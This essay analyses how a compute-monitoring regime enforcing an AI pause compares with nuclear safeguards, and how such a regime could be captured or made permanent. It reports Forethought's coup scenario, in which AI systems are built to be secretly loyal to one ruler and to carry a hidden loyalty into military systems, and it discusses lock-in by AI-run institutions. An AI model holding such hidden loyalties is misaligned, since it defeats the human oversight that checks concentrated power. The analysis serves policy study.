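A uranium enrichment plant can be harder to find than a large data center, but its past activity is easier to check. Modern centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year using well under 100 kilowatts of electricity, about what a few dozen H100 chips need. A site with 10,000 chips would be far easier to see from above. But inspectors at a suspected enrichment plant can swab the walls for traces of uranium, whereas chips keep no physical trace of what they computed last year. Inspectors at a data center would need logs, which the owner might have falsified or never kept.

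Whether the number of sites supports the defenders or the critics depends on how high the limit is. There are about as many data centres above 10 megawatts as there are sites under nuclear safeguards. But at €139,000 a site, a year of inspections would cost more than a quarter of the price of the chips in a cluster of 16 H100s. The IAEA has faced a similar problem with states that have little or no nuclear material. It does fewer checks in these states under an arrangement that 99 of them had at the end of 2024. The original version exempted states from so much that the agency can no longer draw conclusions about those that still use it, and the agency has been persuading them to switch to a stricter one.

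Nuclear inspectors' biggest advantage is that civilian use is relatively easy to distinguish from military use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, which cannot make a bomb, and highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are easy to identify, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. This is partly why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspectorate. Daley places compute between the two cases, because a large cluster is easy to see but its purpose is hard to determine.

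The speed of training also supports the critics' case. Even at a third of their rated speed, ten thousand H100s would reach MIRI's limit on training in less than four days. An inspector who came once a month, as the IAEA's goal for highly enriched uranium implies, would probably arrive after the run had finished, so inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously. Dozens of existing models already exceed the limit, so crossing it is less alarming than diverting enough uranium for a bomb. But anyone who did train a dangerous model could copy it, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

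Inspectors would have less to fear from old hidden chips than from old hidden plutonium, because chips wear out or become obsolete, while plutonium that a state hid decades ago is still usable. But a compute treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold as training methods improved, which no weapons inspectorate has had to do. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities, its thresholds for nuclear material, for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change.

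Nuclear safeguards barely affect ordinary people, because the cameras are in nuclear plants and most citizens never meet an inspector. The defenders' comparison with nuclear control is therefore fair for a treaty that covers only large data centres, and still reasonable for one that includes universities and small firms. It does not hold for one that covers home computers, which hundreds of millions of households own. The nuclear regime also offers little guidance on restricting researchers, since the IAEA monitors material and facilities and does not decide what scientists may publish.

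## How a monitoring regime could be turned to authoritarian use

The American agents who used UN inspections in Iraq for their own spying never controlled the inspectorate. Authoritarian capture would go further, with a state, faction or official using a monitoring regime to gain or keep power that courts, voters and other governments can no longer check. This could happen in at least four ways, and a design that prevents one of them may do nothing to prevent the others.

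### Four routes to capture

| Route | What the regime must hold | Designs that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| A leading state uses the regime against its rivals | Detailed knowledge of rivals' data centres, and a right to punish or attack | Each government reports only on itself, or inspectors get only a yes or no |
| A government uses the data against its own citizens | Records of named people, such as researchers or users of AI models | Registers of large sites; power meters |
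| Officials of the monitoring body gain power over the supply of compute | The right to grant or refuse chips and permits, or a way to switch chips off | Bodies that only inspect and report |
| The regime's purposes widen by degrees | Data that outlasts the check, and authority to change the rules | Fixed mandates that only a new treaty can change |

The MIRI draft protects the United States and China from each other, because their council must agree unanimously before inspectors enter a suspicious site. It protects other countries much less, because if both governments wanted to hold back a competitor in France or India, they could send in inspectors and refuse it training permits while claiming to be preventing superintelligence.

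A regime also needs a way to respond if a state expels the inspectors. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects that this may have to be the threat of cyber or military attack. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) He suggests that states might build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that the threat would be credible if the agreement broke down. This would reassure the stronger military power more than the weaker one, whose computing industry would be within reach of the stronger one's missiles.

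A monitoring agreement would change least in countries that already spy freely on their own citizens. It would matter more in a democracy, where the police would gain a lawful reason to keep lists of computer scientists, read their messages and follow their careers. An authoritarian member could also learn about people outside its borders, for instance by interviewing scientists who had emigrated.

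Officials who decide who may buy chips or start a training run could favour their friends, take bribes or punish a government that criticised them. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's tracking scheme, for example, chips would by default go only to buyers inside the agreement, so whoever decided on membership would in effect ration them. Officials who can only inspect and report have little to bargain with. The IAEA can report that a state has enriched uranium in secret, but it can't shut the plant.

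Almost any workable monitoring regime could gradually be put to wider uses. A treaty with a fixed threshold would guard against this best, but it would stop working as training got cheaper, so its drafters have to let someone change the threshold. The MIRI draft also lets an international office revise the list of restricted research. Officials could use such powers as the drafters intended for years before anyone used them for something else.

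### A switch for every chip

The most direct power over compute would be the ability to disable chips remotely. Manufacturers could build chips that run only with a valid licence, a short message that the licensing authority signs with a secret key. The chip would check the signature and work until the licence expired, perhaps after a month or a set number of operations. It would then stop or slow drastically until it received a new licence. Officials could therefore disable a chip without physical access to it by not renewing its licence.

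Such a switch appeals to people who want limits on AI because it could end a forbidden training run without a military strike. But no weapons inspectorate has ever had a comparable power. Whoever held the key could stop a rival's AI industry within a month, or disable the chips that a newspaper or an opposition party depended on. Often the threat alone would be enough to force compliance. Abuse would also be hard to prove, because a refusal could be passed off as an administrative delay.

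Sharing the key between governments as a safeguard would create a dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each held a key. If every renewal needed both signatures, either government could shut down all the world's licensed chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each government could keep its own chips running even if it broke the rules.

Suppose two governments control shutdowns of AI compute, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the hands of someone who would abuse that power. If either can order a shutdown alone, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one is in the wrong hands. If both must agree, the chance that both are in the wrong hands is only 1 per cent, but either government could protect a cheat by refusing.

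A gentler approach would build limits into the hardware. Carlsmith cites Anthony Aguirre's list of possible features, including speed limits, metering and restrictions on which other chips a chip can connect to. The risk of capture depends on whether anyone can adjust the limit later. If the factory sets a restriction permanently, as with the chips MIRI hopes for that can run models but not train them, nobody has continuing power over the chip's owner. Adjustable limits would give someone that power, as would the operating licences that Bill Foster wants for advanced processors.

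### What the critics fear

Nora Belrose opposed an AI pause in 2023 for two reasons. She thought governments were unlikely ever to set up a worldwide pause that achieved its aims. She also argued that if they did, the global institutions enforcing it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she regards as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Evidence that enforcement could work would therefore not reassure her.

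She argued the first ground at length and left the second largely to others in the debate, including Matthew Barnett. On the first, she predicted that a pause in only some countries would push research into illegal laboratories and less careful states. She also predicted that the pausing countries would be tempted to go to war to stop the others' research before it got too far. A leading state that used a monitoring regime against its rivals would have the same motive of stopping their research.

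Her conclusion depends heavily on her optimism about AI. She thought researchers were already doing well at making models behave as intended, and that almost all the catastrophic risk from AI's own behaviour came from sudden jumps in capability. She also thought a pause would make such jumps more likely. For someone who believes this, even a small added risk of tyranny outweighs the benefits of a pause. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could accept her view of the risk of tyranny and still want the pause.

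The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* focuses on control of compute and was written by an expert on AI computing who advised the American government on chip export controls. It argues that whoever ran a strict regime would have great power, because the controls would be severe and compute would be extremely important. It considers this especially dangerous at a time of rapid democratic backsliding, when politicians are more likely to be able to use such powers to make their own rule permanent. The resulting society could plausibly be worse than no future at all, because it could contain vast suffering.

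The same essay disputes the comparison between AI chips and uranium. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the fuel and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. Chips, like electricity, are a general-purpose technology, so inspectors would have to look at the users to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would block only the excessively risky uses and leave everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

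This objection is much stronger against some regimes than others. A register of large clusters contains no information about the people who use them. Checking the size of a training run is easier than judging whether a particular use is dangerous, and the privacy-preserving checks that researchers have proposed for data centres mostly attempt the easier task. But a regime that scanned everyone's questions to AI models to catch restricted research would fit the essay's description well. The essay accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to check who is buying. It concludes that draconian controls would probably create more risk than they removed, but this is a personal judgement, and the essay does not estimate either risk.

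In 2019 Bostrom presented surveillance as a possible way for civilisation to survive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions it among the ways a pause could go wrong. The paper asks when people who are alive today should want superintelligence. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. In the simplest version of his model, building it at once increases life expectancy if x, the probability that it kills everyone, satisfies

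(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. When he allows for safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. The calculation leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith calls a glaring moral omission. Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would delay for at least several years.

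Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus, built to enforce a pause on AI, could shift the future "in a more totalitarian direction". He does not explain how this would happen or how likely it is, and he says his list of dangers is brief and is not a policy recommendation.

He also argues that if a pause exempted national security, AI work would move from companies into the military, where there is less transparency and democratic oversight. That would raise the risk of somebody using AI to stage a coup. If a halt exempted armies to win their support, they would have the most dangerous AI systems as well as their weapons.

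### Powers that outgrew their purpose

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. For more than four years the president authorised the programme, renewing it every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. The public found out in June 2013, through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

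The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, then investigated, and its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the records of every number in contact with the suspect's number, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

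PCLOB found no case in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It found a series of breaches of the court's rules, which it blamed on the programme's size and complexity, but no deliberate abuse. It still warned of "mission creep", the gradual extension of a power to new purposes, and of officials using such data to blackmail or harass people, as American officials had done in the twentieth century. It concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it, though two of the five members disagreed with parts of the report.

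A year later, the government had still not carried out that recommendation, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. In 2015 the USA Freedom Act banned bulk collection under this law. The NSA eventually halted the narrower programme that replaced it, after weighing the programme's intelligence value against its costs and problems with the data, according to a later PCLOB report.

In this case, the amount of data grew while the purpose stayed the same. Lawyers stretched a law about records relevant to particular investigations to cover almost everyone's records, and the judges who agreed had heard only the government's side. The case is good evidence that officials can widen a power in secret, but it is not evidence of repression.

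Governments have used data for purposes they had ruled out or that the rules forbade. In 2020 Singapore's government said it would use data from its TraceTogether app, which recorded who had been near whom, only to trace COVID-19 infections. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and the police had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. In the United States, a court opinion published in 2023 described improper FBI searches of a foreign-intelligence database for information on people arrested during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

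The police would have little interest in a compute regime that recorded chips and electricity use, but one that stored people's questions to AI models would be at least as tempting as these databases, because people tell AI models about their health, politics and crimes.

### When AI does the watching

Surveillance states used to need enormous staffs. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 170,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 people. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 130 million people.

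AI removes much of this limit, because a program can read everything and pass on only what looks interesting. People speak around 16,000 words a day on average. In 2025 the cheapest commercial language models cost about 10 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) they read. At that price, a model could read a transcript of everything a person said in a year for less than a dollar. Recording and transcribing it all would cost more, and a cheap model would misunderstand a good deal.

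Governments have started to use AI to monitor what people say. In March 2025 the American press reported that the State Department planned to use it to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Some proposals for verifying a halt to AI development also rely on software that can read large amounts of text. Aaron Scher proposes automated reviews of researchers' code and users' questions so that people don't have to read them, but a government could use the same software for other purposes.

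Even simple automation can change what a safeguard does. From 2012 the NSA periodically ran automated searches of its phone-records database for every approved number, instead of relying on analysts to enter each query, and put all the results in a separate store. An official's approval of one number thus became a standing search of everybody within three steps of contact from it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) recommended that analysts should have to show reasonable suspicion before searching the separate store too.

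Human watchers also limit their employers, because they can refuse, resign or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this is why even dictators have depended on other people. A ruler could replace officials with AI systems loyal to nobody else, and these could help with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents. They would also make strikes and civil disobedience less effective. The public learned of the telephone programme, for example, because Snowden, a human contractor, had access to the files. An agency whose analysts were all AI systems would employ fewer people who could reveal such a programme.

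Forethought describes AI that outperforms the best human experts, and it supports its argument with scenarios rather than real cases. Present systems make more mistakes, and someone still has to arrest the people they flag. But a repressive government can tolerate more errors than an arms inspector can. False alarms could waste years of an inspector's search for one hidden training run, while a ruler who wants to frighten critics may not much mind questioning some innocent people.

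### How far the replies go

Defenders of a halt say that watching AI chips is not the same as watching citizens. This is a good answer to the fear of repression at home if the threshold for monitoring is high and inspectors record only chips, sites and electricity. It does not address the risk that a leading state would bully others or that officials would ration compute. It answers the concern that the regime's purposes would gradually widen only if monitoring could stay limited to chips.

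Carlsmith doubts that compute controls alone could enforce a pause in AI development for long. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Carlsmith calculates from this that if the leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. To be very confident that nobody was doing such research in secret, governments would need surveillance that he considers "much scarier" than anything that monitoring compute requires. He guesses that a large coalition could rely on compute controls for at least a few years, which he thinks would be the most valuable years for safety research. After that, governments would have to choose between ending the pause and monitoring researchers closely.

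The best protection against capture by one leading state is to have inspectors from rival states check each other. Chinese and American inspectors would each have good reason to expose the other side's abuses, and their presence would also make it harder for one official to take control. But this protects only those who have inspectors. The two governments could agree to pressure a third country, and neither has much reason to object when the other represses its own people. China, for example, would probably not risk a treaty against superintelligence to defend an American programmer's privacy.

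A third reply is that an uncontrolled race also concentrates power. According to Forethought, only three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had ever topped the rankings on one hard science test by April 2025. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. Once AI can do AI research, one of them might pull far ahead, and its head could build AI systems that were secretly loyal to him, even with no monitoring regime in place.

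Forethought's example of an AI-enabled coup involves a government centralising AI development. In the scenario, the United States puts advanced AI development and the compute for it under a single authority in 2030. The man in charge replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build a hidden loyalty to him into military systems, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any central project as resistant to coups as possible. It also wants developers to share information about how they use their compute, so some monitoring could reduce the risk of a coup.

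The comparison with a race does not make any of the four routes less likely, but it does make capture a poor reason to prefer no controls at all. The risk also depends on the kind of control. If a halt worked and had no military exemption, nobody would have an AI system able to carry out the coup Forethought describes. A managed slowdown, in which approved projects keep advancing, would need less intrusive policing but would leave very powerful systems in a few hands.

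The slowdown would also lack a neutral regulator of the kind that exists domestically. Carlsmith points out that the American aviation regulator can approve an aircraft without building one because it is a third party that competing manufacturers can trust with their secrets. The United States and China have no such third party, and each would expect the other's staff on an international body to pass on what they learned. The two countries could avoid this by sharing everything in a joint project, but then the people who decide whether AI may advance would also control the AI.

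Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. These measures address the fears that officials would control compute and that the regime's purposes would widen, which the other replies largely leave unanswered. The telephone programme shows how weak a sunset clause can be on its own. The secret court renewed its order about every 90 days, roughly 30 times between 2006 and early 2014, and Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 itself. The next expiry, in June 2015, did force a change, but by then the programme was public knowledge. That kind of publicity would be difficult under a compute treaty, because the governments that signed it would want to keep the details of their data centres secret.

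## Whether such a regime could become permanent

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nearly all of those governments have since fallen or softened. If someone captured a compute-monitoring regime and held it for thirty years, the result might be just as terrible, but the survivors could rebuild afterwards. When Nora Belrose put global tyranny on a level with extinction, she meant a tyranny that would never end.

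### What permanence means

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as humanity getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a form with little or no value. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Ord classifies dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. He calls a dystopia "enforced" if only some want it. The usual example is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the Party imposes its rule on everyone else.

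Stable totalitarianism is the same fear in political terms. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by Stephen Clare of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines it as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. Totalitarian rulers try to remake how people think and behave, while ordinary authoritarian rulers mostly want to stay in power. Caplan notes that authoritarian government has lasted well throughout history and may still be the most common kind. A captured compute regime might become authoritarian without becoming totalitarian, and authoritarian regimes have the better record of survival.

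Lock-in is the broader term for a state of affairs so stable that it could last indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it more precisely. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given moment if many outcomes were likely before that moment and far fewer are likely afterwards. Lock-in can therefore be good, for example if it protects basic human rights.

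### What has ended totalitarian rule

The Nazis lost power only because they were defeated in war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Nuclear weapons already make such a defeat less likely for the strongest states. Monitoring compute would add little to their protection, unless one state secretly kept advanced AI that its rivals had given up.

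Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. Caplan argues that the old policies were still workable, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. He thinks the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep accepting the toll. A register of chips would not keep rulers alive or make their successors loyal.

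Succession may not be a major obstacle to a permanent regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. North Korea's regime has also softened little despite twice passing power from father to son.

Caplan believes new leaders moderated their policies mainly because they could see freer countries. Senior party members travelled, noticed that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, but then it learns nothing from abroad and falls behind its rivals. A compute treaty would leave nearly 200 countries with their own governments, so discontented officials would still have other countries to compare with their own. The treaty could weaken this check a little, because it would halt worldwide progress in what might be a very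 important technology, and a closed country would then fall behind more slowly.

Some regimes fall when their enforcers change sides, as the Romanian army did in December 1989, days before the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was shot. Automated surveillance and weapons might prevent this kind of collapse, as Forethought argued in its study of coups, but chip inspections would not.

Caplan ranks popular revolt low among the threats to such a regime. After Stalin, Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He expects better surveillance to make dissent easier to root out but not to make regimes last longer, because the main threat to them comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about technology that could expose those sceptics, such as brain scans.

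By his argument, lie detection looks more dangerous than cameras. Aaron Scher and the Plan A forecasters both hope reliable lie detectors will catch covert AI projects, but a ruler could use the same machines to question possible successors.

Counting chips would not by itself remove any of these checks. Caplan considers world government the most dangerous political development, since it would remove both the foreign armies and the foreign example. He thinks exaggerated fears of doomsday could bring it about. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, no free countries would be left outside it.

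### The probabilities people have offered

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He also said how certain future developments would change his estimate.

| What he assumes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
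| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He bases these judgements on his reading of a few twentieth-century regimes and says they involve guesswork. He gives numbers because calling two risks "serious" doesn't show which is worse. In a post for Econlib (2008), he added that the danger is probably greater than most people think.

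His estimates depend heavily on whether a single world state forms. He puts the risk at 25 per cent with a single state and 5 per cent overall, so he must think the chance of a single state is at most 20 per cent. The risk with one state is 250 times the 0.1 per cent he gives if the number of countries does not fall. A compute treaty that left every country independent would fit that lower estimate, at least at first. But he also expects international agencies to grow. His example is a global environmental agency, which would end up running much of its members' economic policy if it had enough power to do its job. An agency that controlled compute could grow in a similar way if the whole economy came to depend on AI.

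Clare reaches a much lower figure because he breaks the event into steps. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate at least a large part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. His simplified calculation gives a chance below 1 per cent. David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, quotes Clare's figure as about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks the chance that such a regime will control a non-trivial share of humanity's future is considerably higher, though he says he has not thought about it much.

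Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent is 1,500 times Clare's 1 in 30,000. Some of the difference arises because Caplan's figure is for a thousand years of rule and Clare's is for indefinite rule. The rest is disagreement that no data could settle at present, because nobody has observed a totalitarian world state. Neither figure is the chance that a compute treaty would cause such a state.

### What advanced AI would add

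Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of the causes that have ended past regimes. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim is mostly about what is possible, not what is likely.

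To become permanent, the institution would first need to preserve its original goals exactly. Human institutions reinterpret their founders' intentions, but an AI system could store a detailed set of goals, including judgements on many difficult cases, and keep several copies. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted before the next check, the chance of most of them being corrupted would be about 1 in 100,000. Adding more copies would reduce it further.

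The institution would also need loyal staff, and it could replace soldiers and officials who might desert with AI systems that shared its goals. To keep those goals from drifting, it could regularly reset the systems to a tested state, or have fresh copies of the original decide hard cases by majority vote. It could even ban the systems from following lines of reasoning that tended to change their goals.

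Finally, it would have to stop rivals from emerging. Finnveden and colleagues consider having a human-level AI watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips that together were probably at least as fast as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everybody would cost about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. They report that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. But they doubt the institution would need to watch everyone, since it could concentrate on people able to build very destructive weapons or a rival power.

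The argument requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It also requires a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody has yet. Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that the institution could store its goals and defeat rivals, but less sure that they have thought of every way an AI system's values might drift. They are most confident that the institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because if it were willing to give up all growth and invention, it would have little to adapt to.

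### A ban on the tool that permanence needs

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could use advanced AI to preserve goals such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A ban on advanced AI could be another such goal, but the institution would need advanced AI to preserve it, so it would have to break its own rule.

A regime that really prevented advanced AI would have to govern through people, who die, disagree about the succession, hear news from abroad and sometimes refuse orders. It could still be cruel and last for decades, like the regimes Caplan studied. But to show that it could be permanent, critics of a halt need to explain how it would stay in power without advanced AI.

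The most likely way for such a regime to become permanent is for its rulers to exempt themselves from the limits. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a dominant institution whose AI is very stable but not the most capable possible. To protect itself, the institution might have to stop everyone else from building something better. Like a compute treaty, it would need limits on training and people to enforce them, and outsiders might find it hard to tell the two apart. The exemption could be secret, or it could be the national security exemption that Bostrom warned about. For supporters of a halt, the assurance that the regime won't become permanent is therefore only as good as the checks on the governments enforcing it.

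Caplan thinks a regime could become permanent without AGI. He worries about drugs that make people docile, genetic selection for obedience, and longer lives for leaders, and the MIRI draft would let medical research continue. His estimates are therefore a reason to fear a world government even if it kept its promise about AI.

The end of a halt could also be more dangerous than the halt. Most supporters want it to last until researchers know how to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a permanent regime would need the same knowledge. Whoever decided when to end the halt and who could build first would be in a very strong position. A race without a halt raises the same problem, but a treaty would at least let governments agree in advance on who controlled the first systems.

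A captured regime might also become bad at policing compute. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian countries are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Inspectors who feared their superiors could also be slow to report a covert training run.

### Pauses that never end

A ban could also become permanent without anyone seizing power. In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would adopt legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end. He thought governments might ban the technology outright, extend a temporary pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, which is roughly how he saw American nuclear power since 1990.

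He expected the pause to be extended by default, since he doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe. A long pause would also look more dangerous to lift, because developers could suddenly use everything they had learned and all the chips made in the meantime. People who wanted the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would lobby to keep it.

His main example is Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to close every plant. The last reactors shut in 2023. But the moratorium returned Germany to an older policy, because a 2002 law had already committed the country to phasing out nuclear power and the government had only recently given the plants more time. Japan, where the accident happened, had stopped all its reactors by 2013 and began restarting some in 2015.

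Some moratoriums end. Biologists halted certain experiments in combining genes in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it began funding it again with a new system of review. In both cases, new rules replaced the ban. Bans on human cloning have lasted, but few people have much to gain from lifting them. Demand for AI is enormous, so a pause on AI would be more like the ones that ended, unless nobody can write rules that the public trusts. Half a dozen examples are too few to estimate how often pauses become permanent.

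One of his examples of a lasting ban, the ban on nuclear testing, broke down at first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks, nearly two years before the three signed the test-ban treaty. Rivals have often abandoned signed treaties too. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, accusing Russia of cheating. One important member can end a treaty by leaving, whereas a parliament has to act to lift a national ban.

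The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence for Barnett's argument. It took effect in 1970 for a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But more than fifty years of inspections have not produced a world government, and a member can still leave with three months' notice. So a control regime can last a long time without becoming a tyranny or locking anyone in.

Barnett also thought the damage could outlast the ban. He argued that the two halves of Germany had similar political cultures before the Iron Curtain divided them, yet decades after reunification East Germans were still much more likely to vote for socialist politicians. Similarly, the distrust and corruption that a worldwide police state created might persist after it allowed AI again. The example is a reasonable warning about lasting harm but poor evidence that such a state could be permanent, because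 the East German state lasted only 41 years and collapsed within months once the Soviet Union would no longer defend it.

### Collapse, entrenchment, or both

Many of Barnett's opponents instead expected an international ban to break down too easily. One commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This shows that repressive governments are common, but not that rival governments would agree to share one.

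Belrose feared both outcomes. She expected member states to quarrel over when to lift the pause, perhaps violently, while countries outside it caught up. She also thought a pause would make sudden jumps in capability more likely. If the performance of AI chips for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. When the pause failed, developers could start using all that hardware at once. The jump should be smaller under a treaty that also restricted chip production, as the MIRI draft would.

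Both fears can be true of one regime, because they describe different things that could happen to it. Suppose that in each year there is a probability c that the regime collapses and a much smaller probability l that somebody captures it for good. If nothing else can end it, the chance that it eventually becomes permanent is

l / (l + c)

If, for illustration, the regime had a 10 per cent chance of collapse and a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent capture each year, it would end in permanent tyranny about 1 per cent of the time. If better enforcement and stronger institutions cut the yearly chance of collapse to 1 per cent, that figure would rise to about 9 per cent, because the regime would face the same yearly risk of capture for longer.

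One could also follow the other. If a treaty collapsed after its leading members had spent years keeping their best researchers and chips together in secure facilities, one of them might rush ahead of everyone else and gain the kind of dominance that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Or each government could keep the powers it had acquired at home, including its lists of researchers and the right to read their messages, after the treaty that justified them had ended.

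A sunset clause would make permanent capture less likely. With the 1 per cent chance of collapse, a regime that had to close after twenty years would have just under a 2 per cent chance of permanent capture instead of 9 per cent. But governments would have to let the ban lapse on that date even if nobody had learned how to make AI safe.
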